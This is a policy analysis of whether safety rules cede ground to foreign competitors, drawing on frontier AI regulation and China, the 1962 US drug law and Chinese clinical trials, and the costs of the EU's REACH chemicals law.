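### When fear of a rival weakens rules

Governments can also loosen their rules because they fear a rival. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that when each country tries to get ahead this way, all of them become more exposed.

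The claim that a safety rule would cede ground to a rival depends on three assumptions: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that being first adds more to security than oversight would. Abiri rejects all three because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and racing ahead spreads dangerous abilities more widely.

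The evidence for the first two objections is uneven. A gap in test scores is hard to convert into months, and the claim that investment flows toward regulated markets is difficult to reconcile with the fall in European venture deals after GDPR. But Abiri's objection holds even if a rule cedes some ground, as long as that ground is worth less than the harm the country would do to itself by dropping the rule.

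A simple model shows why that comparison matters. Suppose two countries have the same safety rule. If only one drops it, that country takes ground worth g from the other. If both drop it, neither gains ground. Each country that drops the rule also causes harm h at home and harm k abroad. The table gives the first country's result, compared with both keeping the rule.

| | Rival keeps its rule | Rival drops its rule |
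|---|---|---|
| Country keeps its rule | 0 | −g − k |
| Country drops its rule | g − h | −h − k |

If g is larger than h, each country does better by dropping the rule, whatever the other does. With invented values of g = 5, h = 3 and k = 2, a country that drops the rule gets 2 instead of 0 if its rival keeps the rule, and −5 instead of −7 if its rival drops it. Both countries therefore drop the rule and get −5 each, though they would each get 0 if both kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If g is only 2, a country that drops the rule gets −1 instead of 0 if its rival keeps the rule, and −5 instead of −4 if its rival drops it, so it does better to keep the rule even if its rival won't.

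In effect, Abiri claims that g is smaller than h. If that is right, no treaty is necessary, and governments that deregulate are making a mistake. Abiri blames companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. If g is larger than h, opponents of a one-sided rule have a point, but it is a better argument for an agreement with the rival than for having no rule. A large spillover share makes g smaller, because a leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers.

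President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI clearly shows how competition with a rival can weaken a rule. He canceled the signing of an earlier draft hours before it was due, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. Two weeks later he signed a version that invites companies to submit powerful models for government testing 30 days before release, instead of the draft's 90. China's rules already required testing before release and China hadn't loosened them, so American officials were reacting to its progress rather than its rules.

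### How far frontier AI rules have converged

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of frontier AI rules and commitments as of June 2026. Six are state bills, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI models, a set of commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks.

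The laws differ more in which models they cover. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ computing operations used in training. SB 53 and the RAISE Act begin at ten times that amount, and apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. In May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above the state threshold, all from OpenAI or xAI. So although the state laws don't exempt Chinese companies, they may not have applied to any. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have covered some cheaper distilled models, probably because of DeepSeek, but New York's legislators removed that provision.

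The rules have weakened in some ways as they converged. Earlier drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation of models, but the final laws do not. The newer state bills also omit SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. But Illinois made outside evaluation mandatory, and New York added loss of control over AI to the risks its law covers. Most of the measures that became law are things leading companies already did. That fits Vogel's account, since companies have little reason to fight a rule that they already follow and that may burden a less careful competitor.

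CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains the similarities. The same companies, researchers and advocacy groups helped draft many of these texts at about the same time. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the EU code. Most state bills still use the computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order. This kind of convergence will probably reach China more slowly, since none of the participating companies CSIS lists is Chinese. The Seoul commitments are a partial exception, because the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai, also signed them.

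Leaders and executives signed the latest attempt at an international standard, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on November 9, 2026, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a Dutch copy from the next day, also lists Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but omits the company Sakana AI.

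The Paris Call is a diplomatic statement with no penalties. Its firmest promises come from developers, who commit to disclosing their models' abilities and known risks, and to having ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. These voluntary promises come close to what made SB 1047 so controversial. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk." Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Signers also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. They commit in general terms to early warning systems and to sharing information about serious incidents, but set no reporting deadlines.

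*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The text sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google did sign a different set of ten principles in December, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse). No Chinese company is on either list of Paris signers, so the Paris Call is one-sided with respect to China, but its promises are too loose to slow anyone much.

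China's new AI cooperation body has 29 founding signatories and a headquarters in Shanghai, but no major Western democracy among its members, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. It is meant to help developing countries with infrastructure and skills, so it is not an obvious place to negotiate limits on frontier models.

### The rules China already has

China has been regulating AI seriously since 2021, beginning with recommendation algorithms and then deepfakes. It now has more than half a dozen binding national regulations. The 2023 regulation on generative AI has had by far the most impact, according to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026). The regulation requires companies to register a model with the government and test it before releasing it to the public. They must ask the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects,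 from subversion of state power to age discrimination, and it must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly." They must also screen their training data. More recent rules require labels on AI-generated content and address psychological harm to users and job losses.

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and has largely caught up with the United States in that time. He thinks capital, researchers and computing power matter far more than regulation, and he doesn't claim that the rules caused China's progress. He also credits Beijing's practice of writing narrow rules and revising them as officials learn. After years of meetings with companies, regulators understood the technology better and enforcement became more reasonable.

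Sheehan's history refutes the claim that a country cannot regulate AI and compete, but it does not show that the rules had no downside. He reports that some companies waited several months for approval, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications instead. Nobody knows what those companies would have built. Part of the 14 months that Chinese developers needed to match GPT-4 fell after the regulation took effect, so the rules may have added to that delay. If the rules delayed Chinese models by two months, today's six-month lead over them would be four months without the rules, and China would still have caught up most of the way.

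An American testing rule might also set developers back more than China's did. China's rule covers services offered to the public in China, so a company can train and study a model while it waits. Leading American developers don't offer their chatbots there, so customers had no obvious foreign alternative during the delay. The tests also differ. A company can pass a test of political answers partly by filtering what its model says, but finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon may take experts weeks.

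The 2023 regulation was mainly meant to protect censorship, so a Chinese company can satisfy it without checking whether its model can carry out a cyberattack. China has an AI safety body, a network of existing institutions that represents the country abroad and advises the government, but as of June 2025 it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). China therefore regulates AI heavily, but mostly not against the dangers that American frontier laws address.

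In the delay formula, r should include only rules that China adopts from now on. Any delay these existing rules cause is already part of the measured gap between American and Chinese models, so including it in r would count it twice.

Whether China adopts new rules may depend on how secure its leaders feel. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie paper that Sheehan co-wrote, describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders favor growth when they feel behind and control when they feel strong. If so, new rules become more likely as China catches up. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) argues instead that a country that has almost caught up is unlikely to agree to slow down. Both could be right, because Beijing can tighten control over companies and content without slowing research.

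### China's answer to calls for a slowdown

Two days after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). But Amodei had also asked Washington to restrict China's access to chips, and ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents the ministry's remarks as a reply to that request. The remarks are therefore poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to a slowdown that applied equally to both countries. A Chinese commentary in August had left open the possibility of a joint slowdown, saying that all parties must set any limits on AI together, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes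 Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*.

Senior Chinese advisers objected to slowing AI development as such at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays about the pace of AI. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that hinder it "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gong Ke, who heads a national institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

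Neither adviser opposed all safety rules. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Gong cited civil aviation as an industry that innovates under strict safety rules, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, cautioned that leading companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. This is a problem for Gao's proposal, because a rule aimed only at dangerous systems requires someone to recognize them in time. The advisers' remarks don't commit the government, but they do indicate which rules have support among people close to it.

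The two governments have a possible channel for the narrower rules. After Xi Jinping and Trump met in Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. The status of both is unclear, and the officials involved apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting at the November APEC summit in Shenzhen. Gong suggested starting with a shared definition of an AI accident and a list of incidents to report. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) had recommended in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the two governments use the talks to exchange technical practices on problems such as cyberattacks and weapons, and leave export controls out.

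### Which AI rules could spread to China

Foreign markets will probably do less to spread frontier AI rules than they did to spread privacy rules. A Chinese company that sells access to its models in Europe has to obey European law there. Because training is expensive, it also has a reason to train one model for all its customers, so a rule about how it trains or tests that model could affect what it does everywhere. But a company can switch labels and filters on for one country and off for another, and the threat of losing customers has little effect on a company that only publishes a model's weights.

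Most of the pressure therefore has to come from Beijing's own interests. China confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law, which could impose some new duties fairly soon. The ratings in the table are judgments based on what China already requires and what its officials and advisers have supported.

| Kind of rule | Chance of spreading to China | Reason |
|---|---|---|
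| Content labels and protection of vulnerable users | Already present in some form | Beijing has its own reasons to want them. |
| Tests for dangerous abilities before release | Fair | Registration and testing already exist, but the tests are mainly political. |
| Incident reporting | Fair to good | Gong supports it, and the two governments have announced a notification mechanism. |
| Limits on systems that rewrite their own goals | Fair | Gao supports them, but nobody has agreed on how to identify such systems. |
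| Public safety frameworks and independent audits | Low in the American form | Chinese companies report mainly to the state. |
| Limits on releasing model weights | Uncertain | Chinese leaders praise open models, but Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on advanced ones. |
| Pauses and limits on the pace of development | Low without a joint agreement | Senior advisers reject them. |

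Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that advanced economies are moving toward compatible rules on children's use of AI, so the first row may also be where Western and Chinese rules could most easily align. But neither those rules nor incident reporting would slow frontier research much on either side, so r would stay close to zero even if China adopted both. The value of r matters most for pauses, and China is unlikely to copy one on its own. An estimate for a unilateral American pause should therefore set r at zero. A higher value would be reasonable only for a pause that China had also agreed to and that other countries could check.

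## Drug approval rules and the pharmaceutical industry

American drug regulation provides decades of evidence on the claim that delay helps foreign competitors. The United States tightened its approval rules in 1962, nine years before Britain took a similar step, and people have argued about the consequences ever since. Stricter rules may make patients wait longer for new medicines, and they may cause the industry to lose research or sales to other countries, but either harm can occur without the other.

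### The 1962 law

Under a 1938 law, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug. Around 1960 thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, nearly all of them outside the United States. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to submit animal results and a study plan before testing it on people. The amendments also ended automatic approval after 60 days. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old safety rule, without a requirement to prove effectiveness.

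The FDA's average time to approve a new drug rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months in the years after 1967, according to rough figures in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, a 1978 study by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas. Critics said that new drugs were reaching foreign patients first and that research would move abroad too. Their reasoning was plausible, because American law made it hard to export a drug that the FDA had not approved, so a company that wanted to sell one in Europe had a reason to build a factory there.

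### Did patients wait longer?

For at least 25 years, American patients did wait longer for new drugs. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Critics called the gap the "drug lag."

*The drug lag*, a later update covering 1977 to 1987, found that Britain's lead in exclusive drugs had shrunk, with 70 available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States. Drugs available in both countries still reached the United States 1.9 years later on average, and that delay had not shortened over the decade. The delay was 3.2 years for heart drugs, 2.9 for cancer drugs and less than one for drugs against infections.

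Some estimates of the lag were much longer. According to the economics website Econlib, researchers at Tufts University found that 72 percent of the drugs the FDA approved in 1985 and 1986 had been available abroad earlier, by an average of 5.5 years. That average leaves out the drugs Americans got first. It also compares the United States with foreign markets in general, and almost any country looks slow when compared with whichever other country approved a drug first.

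Delaying a drug harms patients only if the drug is better than what they already have. Time's *The Drug Lag* reported that in the 1970s the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, admitted that there was a lag but denied that Americans had missed any "significant therapeutic breakthroughs." The treatment of high blood pressure is a strong counterexample. The FDA approved no new drug for it from 1963 to 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. But British patients also suffered more side effects from new drugs, because more new drugs were on sale there.

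The lag ended even though Congress kept requiring proof that drugs were effective. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on more reviewers. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the research on these fees. One study found that the fees accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in review times between 1991 and 2002, and another found no link between the FDA's review time and harmful side effects. Much of the earlier delay had therefore come from a shortage of staff.

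By the 2000s the FDA was ahead. Downing and colleagues (2012) compared it with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Health Canada for drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* recounts that the FDA had the shortest reviews and usually approved a drug first, about three months before the EMA on average. The difference was greater for cancer drugs approved from 2010 to 2019, for which *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* found a median review of 200 days at the FDA and 426 at the EMA. Companies applied to the FDA first for 72 percent of these drugs, but only by a median of 20 days, so the EMA's longer reviews account for most of the gap in approval dates.

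A drug agency can take longer to approve a drug without being stricter. From 2019 to 2021, median approval times were 244 days in the United States, 428 in the EU and 447 in Switzerland, according to *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances*. Yet the three agencies spent similar amounts of time on the scientific assessment itself, between 184 and 218 days. Much of the remaining time went to extra rounds of questions to companies and final paperwork.

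### Did the industry lose ground?

The number of new drugs fell sharply after 1962. Companies introduced 233 drugs with new active ingredients in the United States from 1957 to 1961, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five years after that. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) blamed the 1962 law for the whole fall. He related the number of new drugs from 1948 to 1962 to demand, using measures such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then used that relationship to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and counted the entire shortfall as its effect.

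Grabowski and colleagues objected that this method attributes to the law the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. Researchers might already have made the easiest discoveries. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, and companies might have used the better safety tests that had become available even without the law. Another economist, Martin Baily, had tried to separate the effect of the law from the effect of running out of easy discoveries, and his estimates imply that the law more than tripled the cost of a new drug. But when Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, Baily's measure of how far easy discoveries had run out no longer predicted anything.

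The FDA instead argued that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman's data count against the idea that only useless drugs had disappeared. Expert ratings suggested that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law. New drugs' share of total sales also fell from 20 percent to 5.5 percent, which is hard to explain if the only drugs lost were ones nobody needed.

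Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison to separate the law's effects from worldwide trends. Britain had a strong drug industry and had suffered from thalidomide directly. It began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows research spending per new drug discovered in each country, calculated from their figures, in millions of 1963 dollars.

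| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 16.4 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the cost rose about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, so the American cost roughly doubled relative to the British one.

Grabowski and colleagues then made a more careful estimate with American data from 1954 to 1974. They assumed that without the law, American research would have become less productive at the British rate of 15 percent a year. Even so, they estimated that the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by about 2.3 (e^0.85, because the logarithm of productivity fell by 0.85). Other versions of the calculation gave figures as low as 1.8.

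This is probably an underestimate, because British companies also sold drugs in the United States and the American law raised their costs too. The main weakness is that the British figures begin only two years before the law, and nearly all of the difference between the countries appeared by 1962–66. The last row of the table is somewhat reassuring, because after Britain introduced its own effectiveness rule in 1971, its cost per drug more than doubled, while the American cost rose by about a third.

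The law therefore made American research more expensive. There is also some evidence that research moved abroad. American companies did more of their research abroad in the 1970s, and they introduced a growing share of their discoveries in Britain before the United States. But the FDA removed much of the benefit of leaving because it generally refused to accept foreign trials as proof, so a company that tested a drug abroad had to test it again at home.

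The American slowdown partly spread to Britain, where patients lost some new medicines because of an American law. Companies had usually launched their drugs at home before exporting them, so when American launches fell, fewer American discoveries reached Britain.

In the long run, the feared decline did not happen. The United States is still the largest drug market, and more than half of all new drugs go on sale there first, according to *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan from the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services. Britain did not replace the United States as the center of the industry, though it went nine years without a comparable effectiveness rule.

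### Why the American industry stayed strong

The industry might have done even better without the law, so its success does not prove that the law was harmless. Americans pay much higher prices for patented drugs than Europeans do. The British government has been able to negotiate the prices of widely sold patented drugs since 1961. American patients are also numerous and mostly insured, and the National Institutes of Health pays for much basic research.

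High prices and a large market reward any company that sells in the United States, including Swiss and British ones. They explain why companies want FDA approval early, but not why they would put laboratories in America. Public science better explains the choice of location, because companies gain from being close to university researchers and can hire the people those universities train.

Profits seem to affect how much companies invent. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that making it easier to sell generic drugs discourages innovation, but that patients gain more from lower prices than they lose from reduced innovation. A government that wants more new drugs can therefore offset a costly safety rule by paying more for drugs or protecting them from competition for longer.

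### China and the speed of early trials

People now make the same argument about China. In August 2026 an FDA official wrote in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that the first stage of human testing, called Phase 1, can take up to two years in the United States but takes nine months in China. Clinical Trials Arena's *US launches Operation Trailblazer to strengthen clinical trials* gives averages of 17 months or more in the United States and seven months in China, and reports that Phase 1 trials cost 32 to 52 percent less in China. A Phase 1 trial is small and mainly tests safety, but its results help a company attract investors and partners.

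China has gained ground. Its share of the world's Phase 1 trials passed the American share in 2021. In the first half of 2025, 46 percent of the new molecules entering human trials came from Chinese companies (Goldman Sachs, *China Is Increasing Its Share of Global Drug Development*, 2025). Western companies license many of these drugs, paying for the right to develop and sell them. China's share of global licensing deals rose from 5 percent in 2020 to 32 percent in the first half of 2025 (Sami, *China-made products account for 30% of global deals in 2025*, 2025). Large drug companies got 40 percent of the drugs they licensed in 2025 from China (Gores and House, *Biopharma M&A*, 2026).

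The dollar figures overstate the shift. HHS says global companies spent more than $137 billion to license Chinese drugs in 2025, but totals like this normally include payments that are owed only if a drug succeeds. Gores and House list four large deals from 2026 worth up to $53 billion combined. The buyers agreed to pay $2.8 billion of that up front, or about 5 percent.

Licensing also gives both countries part of the business. The Chinese company gets credit for the discovery and some of the revenue, while the Western company runs later trials and sells the drug. This arrangement may not last. *China drug gambit* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reports that China's newest five-year plan calls for at least five Chinese drugs with global sales above $1 billion each, and that some experts warn that Chinese companies learn from licensing deals how to compete with their partners.

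#### How much of the delay comes from the rule

The FDA's formal review explains little of the difference in speed. A company may begin human trials 30 days after the FDA receives its application, a wait that HHS calls comparable to those in China and Australia. Most of the delay comes before and after the review. Companies apply an average of 380 days after requesting an advisory meeting with the FDA, and ethics review and hospital contracts can then take up to another 13 months. With both delays, the formal review would take less than 4 percent of the total time.

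The FDA is still responsible for some of the delay. Its guidance has been unclear about what a Phase 1 trial requires, so companies run studies they may not need. HHS thinks that requiring only what is necessary could save up to 6 to 12 months. Ethics review is also a safety requirement, though the FDA does not carry it out. Companies cause other delays themselves. HHS cites a finding that 45 percent of changes to trial plans were at least partly avoidable.

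Australia is a useful comparison because it has neither China's huge market nor its industrial policy. Trials there can begin within 70 days of a final plan, and it has one of the world's highest rates of trials per person. This suggests that faster procedures attract early trials, although Australia also gives companies tax refunds for research.

#### How China caught up

China kept regulating drugs as it got ahead. ITIF's *China's Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026) reports that the country's regulator had a backlog of 18,597 applications in 2014 and that approval for a human trial once took 501 days. Reforms that began in 2015 borrowed the American idea of user fees. The regulator expanded its reviewing staff from about 70 to 800 by 2018, published clearer criteria and set a target of 60 working days for trial applications. In 2017 China joined the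 international body that sets common technical standards for drugs. Some experimental treatments can still enter human testing there with less oversight, through trials that individual researchers start.

Economists disagree about how much the faster approvals contributed. Jia and colleagues compared 109 categories of drugs, some of which had gained more from the reform than others. They found that a 227-day cut in approval time was associated with a 68 percent increase in applications for human trials from 2018 to 2021.

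Barwick, Xia and Xia (2026), in *From Free Rider to Innovator*, give insurance the largest share of the credit. From 2016, China's public insurance program began covering many new drugs in return for price cuts, which averaged 50 to 60 percent. Sales rose so much that companies' revenue from these drugs doubled on average. Barwick and colleagues estimate that this reform accounts for 43 percent of the growth in cancer trials, while scientific knowledge and returning researchers account for 24 percent. Faster trial approvals added only about 8 percent to the number of trials, according to VoxDev's *How China became a global pharmaceutical powerhouse* (2026), a summary of the same research.

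The studies address somewhat different questions, since one compares categories of drugs and the other explains the national increase, but they cover overlapping years. If the categories with the largest cuts in waiting time also gained the most insurance coverage, Jia and colleagues would have credited faster approval with some of the effect of insurance. Barwick and colleagues' estimate is more useful for judging a claim about national competition because it compares the two causes directly. It suggests that the United States could match China's approval speed and still face a strong competitor.

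#### The American response

The US government has mostly tried to speed up American trials. In December 2025, the FDA proposed fewer animal tests for some antibody drugs. On June 22, 2026, HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer to bring early research back from countries such as China and Australia (Cooley, *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials*, 2026). The operation's main pilot program pairs drug companies with research institutions that help them prepare their applications. The FDA formally launched the pilot in September (Wu, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, 2026). In *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (2026), Bilodeau doubts that the plan goes far enough.

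Some members of Congress would rather restrict deals with China. A proposed law would have the Treasury review licensing agreements with Chinese biotechnology companies, but the Treasury's draft rules are expected to let most of these agreements continue. Fritz Bittenbender, who chairs the industry group BIO, wants the United States to "outcompete China" rather than restrict it. In November BIO published a seven-part plan to speed up drug development (Wu, 2026, *BIO unveils plan for US to remain biotech’s ‘global leader’*).

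### Answers to the six questions

| Question | The 1962 law and Britain | Early trial rules and China |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the rule bind only one side? | Partly. British companies had to obey it to sell in America, but not to sell at home. | Partly. China has its own review, but a company can avoid American delays by running early trials there. |
| 2. How large is the cost or delay? | Large. The cost of a new drug roughly doubled, and approval took 20 months longer. | The formal review takes 30 days. Unclear requirements may add 6 to 12 months. |
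| 3. Can customers or activity move? | Customers could not. Some research did, but companies had to repeat trials in America. | Early trials move easily. Sales do not. |
| 4. Is the rival close enough, and able? | Yes in research, but Britain's market was much smaller. | Yes. Chinese companies supply nearly half of the new molecules entering trials. |
| 5. Will the rival adopt rules too? | Yes. Britain required proof of effectiveness from 1971. | It already has them, and has made them faster. |
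| 6. Is the rule large beside other causes? | Large for the number of new drugs in the 1960s, but probably not for where the industry ended up. | Probably not. Insurance coverage explains far more of China's growth. |

The argument was right about American patients in the 1960s and 1970s but mostly wrong about the industry. The position is nearly reversed with China, because Americans usually get approved drugs first while early research is moving abroad. A patient group and a biotechnology investor could therefore disagree about whether the FDA is too slow.

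The FDA's new program could show how much of the current loss of trials to China comes from the agency's own procedures. If companies in the program start trials sooner and run more of them in the United States than companies with similar drugs outside it, the procedures matter. If they start sooner but still choose China, cost or access to patients is probably the bigger reason. But companies that join may already be more inclined to run trials in the United States, so the comparison would be more reliable if the FDA selected participants at random from the applicants.

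## Chemical safety rules and the chemical industry

Drug approval mainly takes time, whereas complying with REACH, the chemicals law that the European Union adopted in 2006, mainly costs money. REACH is therefore a good test of the claim that compliance costs shift business to foreign competitors. Its opponents predicted that Germany alone could lose more than a million jobs. Europe's share of world chemical sales has since fallen substantially, and companies have announced the closure of about 9 percent of the continent's chemical capacity. It is hard to work out how much of this REACH caused.

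### What REACH requires

REACH stands for registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least one metric ton of a substance a year must register it with an EU agency in Helsinki and supply data on its hazards and safe use. Larger volumes require more data. Companies that sell the same substance normally share test results and split the cost. The EU can also ban particular uses of a dangerous substance, or make companies seek permission for them.

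The rules before REACH discouraged new products. Companies had to notify regulators of a new substance and test it once they sold as little as 10 kilograms a year, while the roughly 100,000 substances already on the market in 1981 were exempt. REACH set the same threshold of one ton a year for new and existing substances. It gave companies until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register existing substances, depending mostly on how much they sold.

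REACH requires importers to register chemicals too, so within Europe it formally treats foreign and European suppliers alike. But European factories must also register the chemicals they make for export, and many of their competitors abroad do not have to. REACH also rarely requires anyone to register the chemicals in a finished product. A Chinese factory can therefore dye a shirt with an unregistered substance and sell the shirt in Europe, as long as the EU has not restricted the dye, while a European factory could not legally buy the same dye in bulk.

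### The forecasts

In 2002 the BDI, Germany's main industry federation, published a study it had commissioned from the consultancy Arthur D. Little. The study estimated that Germany could lose up to 1.7 million jobs as investment and exports fell and manufacturing costs rose, according to the Financial Times' *Germany fears loss of up to 1.7m jobs* (2002). Carstens (2003) reported in *Chemicals policy ‘threatens German jobs’* that the BDI was still using the figure a year later. ChemSec, which campaigns against hazardous chemicals, puts the losses in the worst of the study's several scenarios at 2.35 million jobs and more than 20 percent of production in *Industry predicted the costs of REACH they were wrong*. Another Arthur D. Little study, for a committee of the European Parliament, predicted a 24.7 percent loss of production, according to CORDIS's *REACH to stifle innovation hears Parliament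 committee*.

The chemical industry employs about 1.2 million people in the whole EU today, so most of the job losses predicted for Germany would have had to occur among the industry's customers, such as carmakers. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, recorded that critics also complained that the study left out economic benefits such as lower occupational health costs. That omission is a serious flaw when judging whether REACH was worth having, but it matters less for a claim about competition, because a company can lose customers even if its workers are healthier.

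In October 2003, after rewriting its proposal to cut costs, the European Commission (2003) estimated direct costs to the chemical industry at €2.3 billion over 11 years, more than €10 billion below its estimate for a draft published earlier that year. The 2002 forecasts were therefore for a more expensive plan than the law the EU eventually adopted, and comparing them with what REACH later cost is a little unfair to the forecasters.

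| Source of the forecast | What it covered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cefic, the European chemical industry's association | Total cost to industry | €20–30 billion |
| European Commission, before the October 2003 revision | Indirect costs to users of chemicals, to 2020 | €14–26 billion |
| European Commission, October 2003 | Direct costs over 11 years | €2.3 billion |
| European Commission, October 2003 | Total cost over 11 to 15 years | €2.8–5.2 billion |
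| Tufts University | Direct costs over 11 years | €3.5 billion |
| Ecofys, a consultancy | Direct costs, from a review of 36 studies | €4 billion |

The figure for indirect costs comes from *Der Streit der Gutachter* (2003), a German article on the competing forecasts. A later European Commission review gives the range for total costs and the health benefits the Commission expected, around €50 billion. The environmental news site edie reported that Ecofys's estimate was higher than the Commission's mainly because the two made different assumptions about how soon computer models could replace laboratory tests. According to edie, the Tufts researchers put indirect costs at one and a half times direct costs, which would bring their total to nearly €9 billion.

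The industry's highest cost estimate, €30 billion over 11 years, comes to €2.7 billion a year, or less than 1 percent of the €313 billion of chemicals that EU companies sold in 1999. A cost of that size could not reduce production by a fifth unless it set off much larger losses. The main fear was that suppliers would stop selling low-volume chemicals rather than pay to register them, and that factories relying on those chemicals would have to redesign their products or move abroad.

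KPMG's *REACH* (2005) is a set of case studies carried out under an agreement between the Commission and industry groups. McLauchlin reported that KPMG looked at 152 substances and rejected the industry's claim that registration costs would drive low-volume chemicals off the market. KPMG found that carmakers and packaging firms would face low costs and a limited risk of losing critical substances. But only six of the companies studied were small or medium-sized, so the study provides little evidence about the firms most likely to struggle.

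### What happened after 2006

Registration cost more than the Commission had predicted but far less than the industry had. In its 2018 review, the Commission put the cost of the first two deadlines at roughly €2.5 billion, already more than its forecast for the whole 11 years. Ecofys's figure of €4 billion looks closer to the final cost. Regulators have more often overestimated total costs than underestimated them, so the Commission's low forecast is an exception. None of these figures covers everything in REACH, which also requires companies to write safety instructions for customers and seek permission to keep using some substances.

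By the 2018 deadline, companies had registered about 21,500 substances, fewer than the Commission's estimate of around 30,000. Suppliers probably withdrew some of the missing substances because registering them was not worth the money. But the estimate was a guess, and a company could also avoid registration by keeping its sales just below a ton. The industry's customers showed no sign of collapse. Total employment in Germany rose by more than 5 million between 2006 and 2019. It might have risen faster without REACH, but a loss of 1.7 million jobs would have been hard to miss.

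Small firms had better grounds for complaint, because the cost of registering a substance does not shrink in proportion to sales:

Registration cost per ton = cost of registration / (tons sold per year × years of sales)

Suppose a large company spends €1 million to register a chemical and sells 100,000 tons of it a year for ten years. Registration adds €1 to the cost of each ton. A small company that spends €50,000 to register a chemical and sells 5 tons a year over the same period pays €1,000 a ton. In 2013 the Commission reduced registration fees for small firms, by up to 95 percent for the smallest. But fees are usually a minor part of the total cost of registration, because a company also has to pay for test data or buy access to someone else's.

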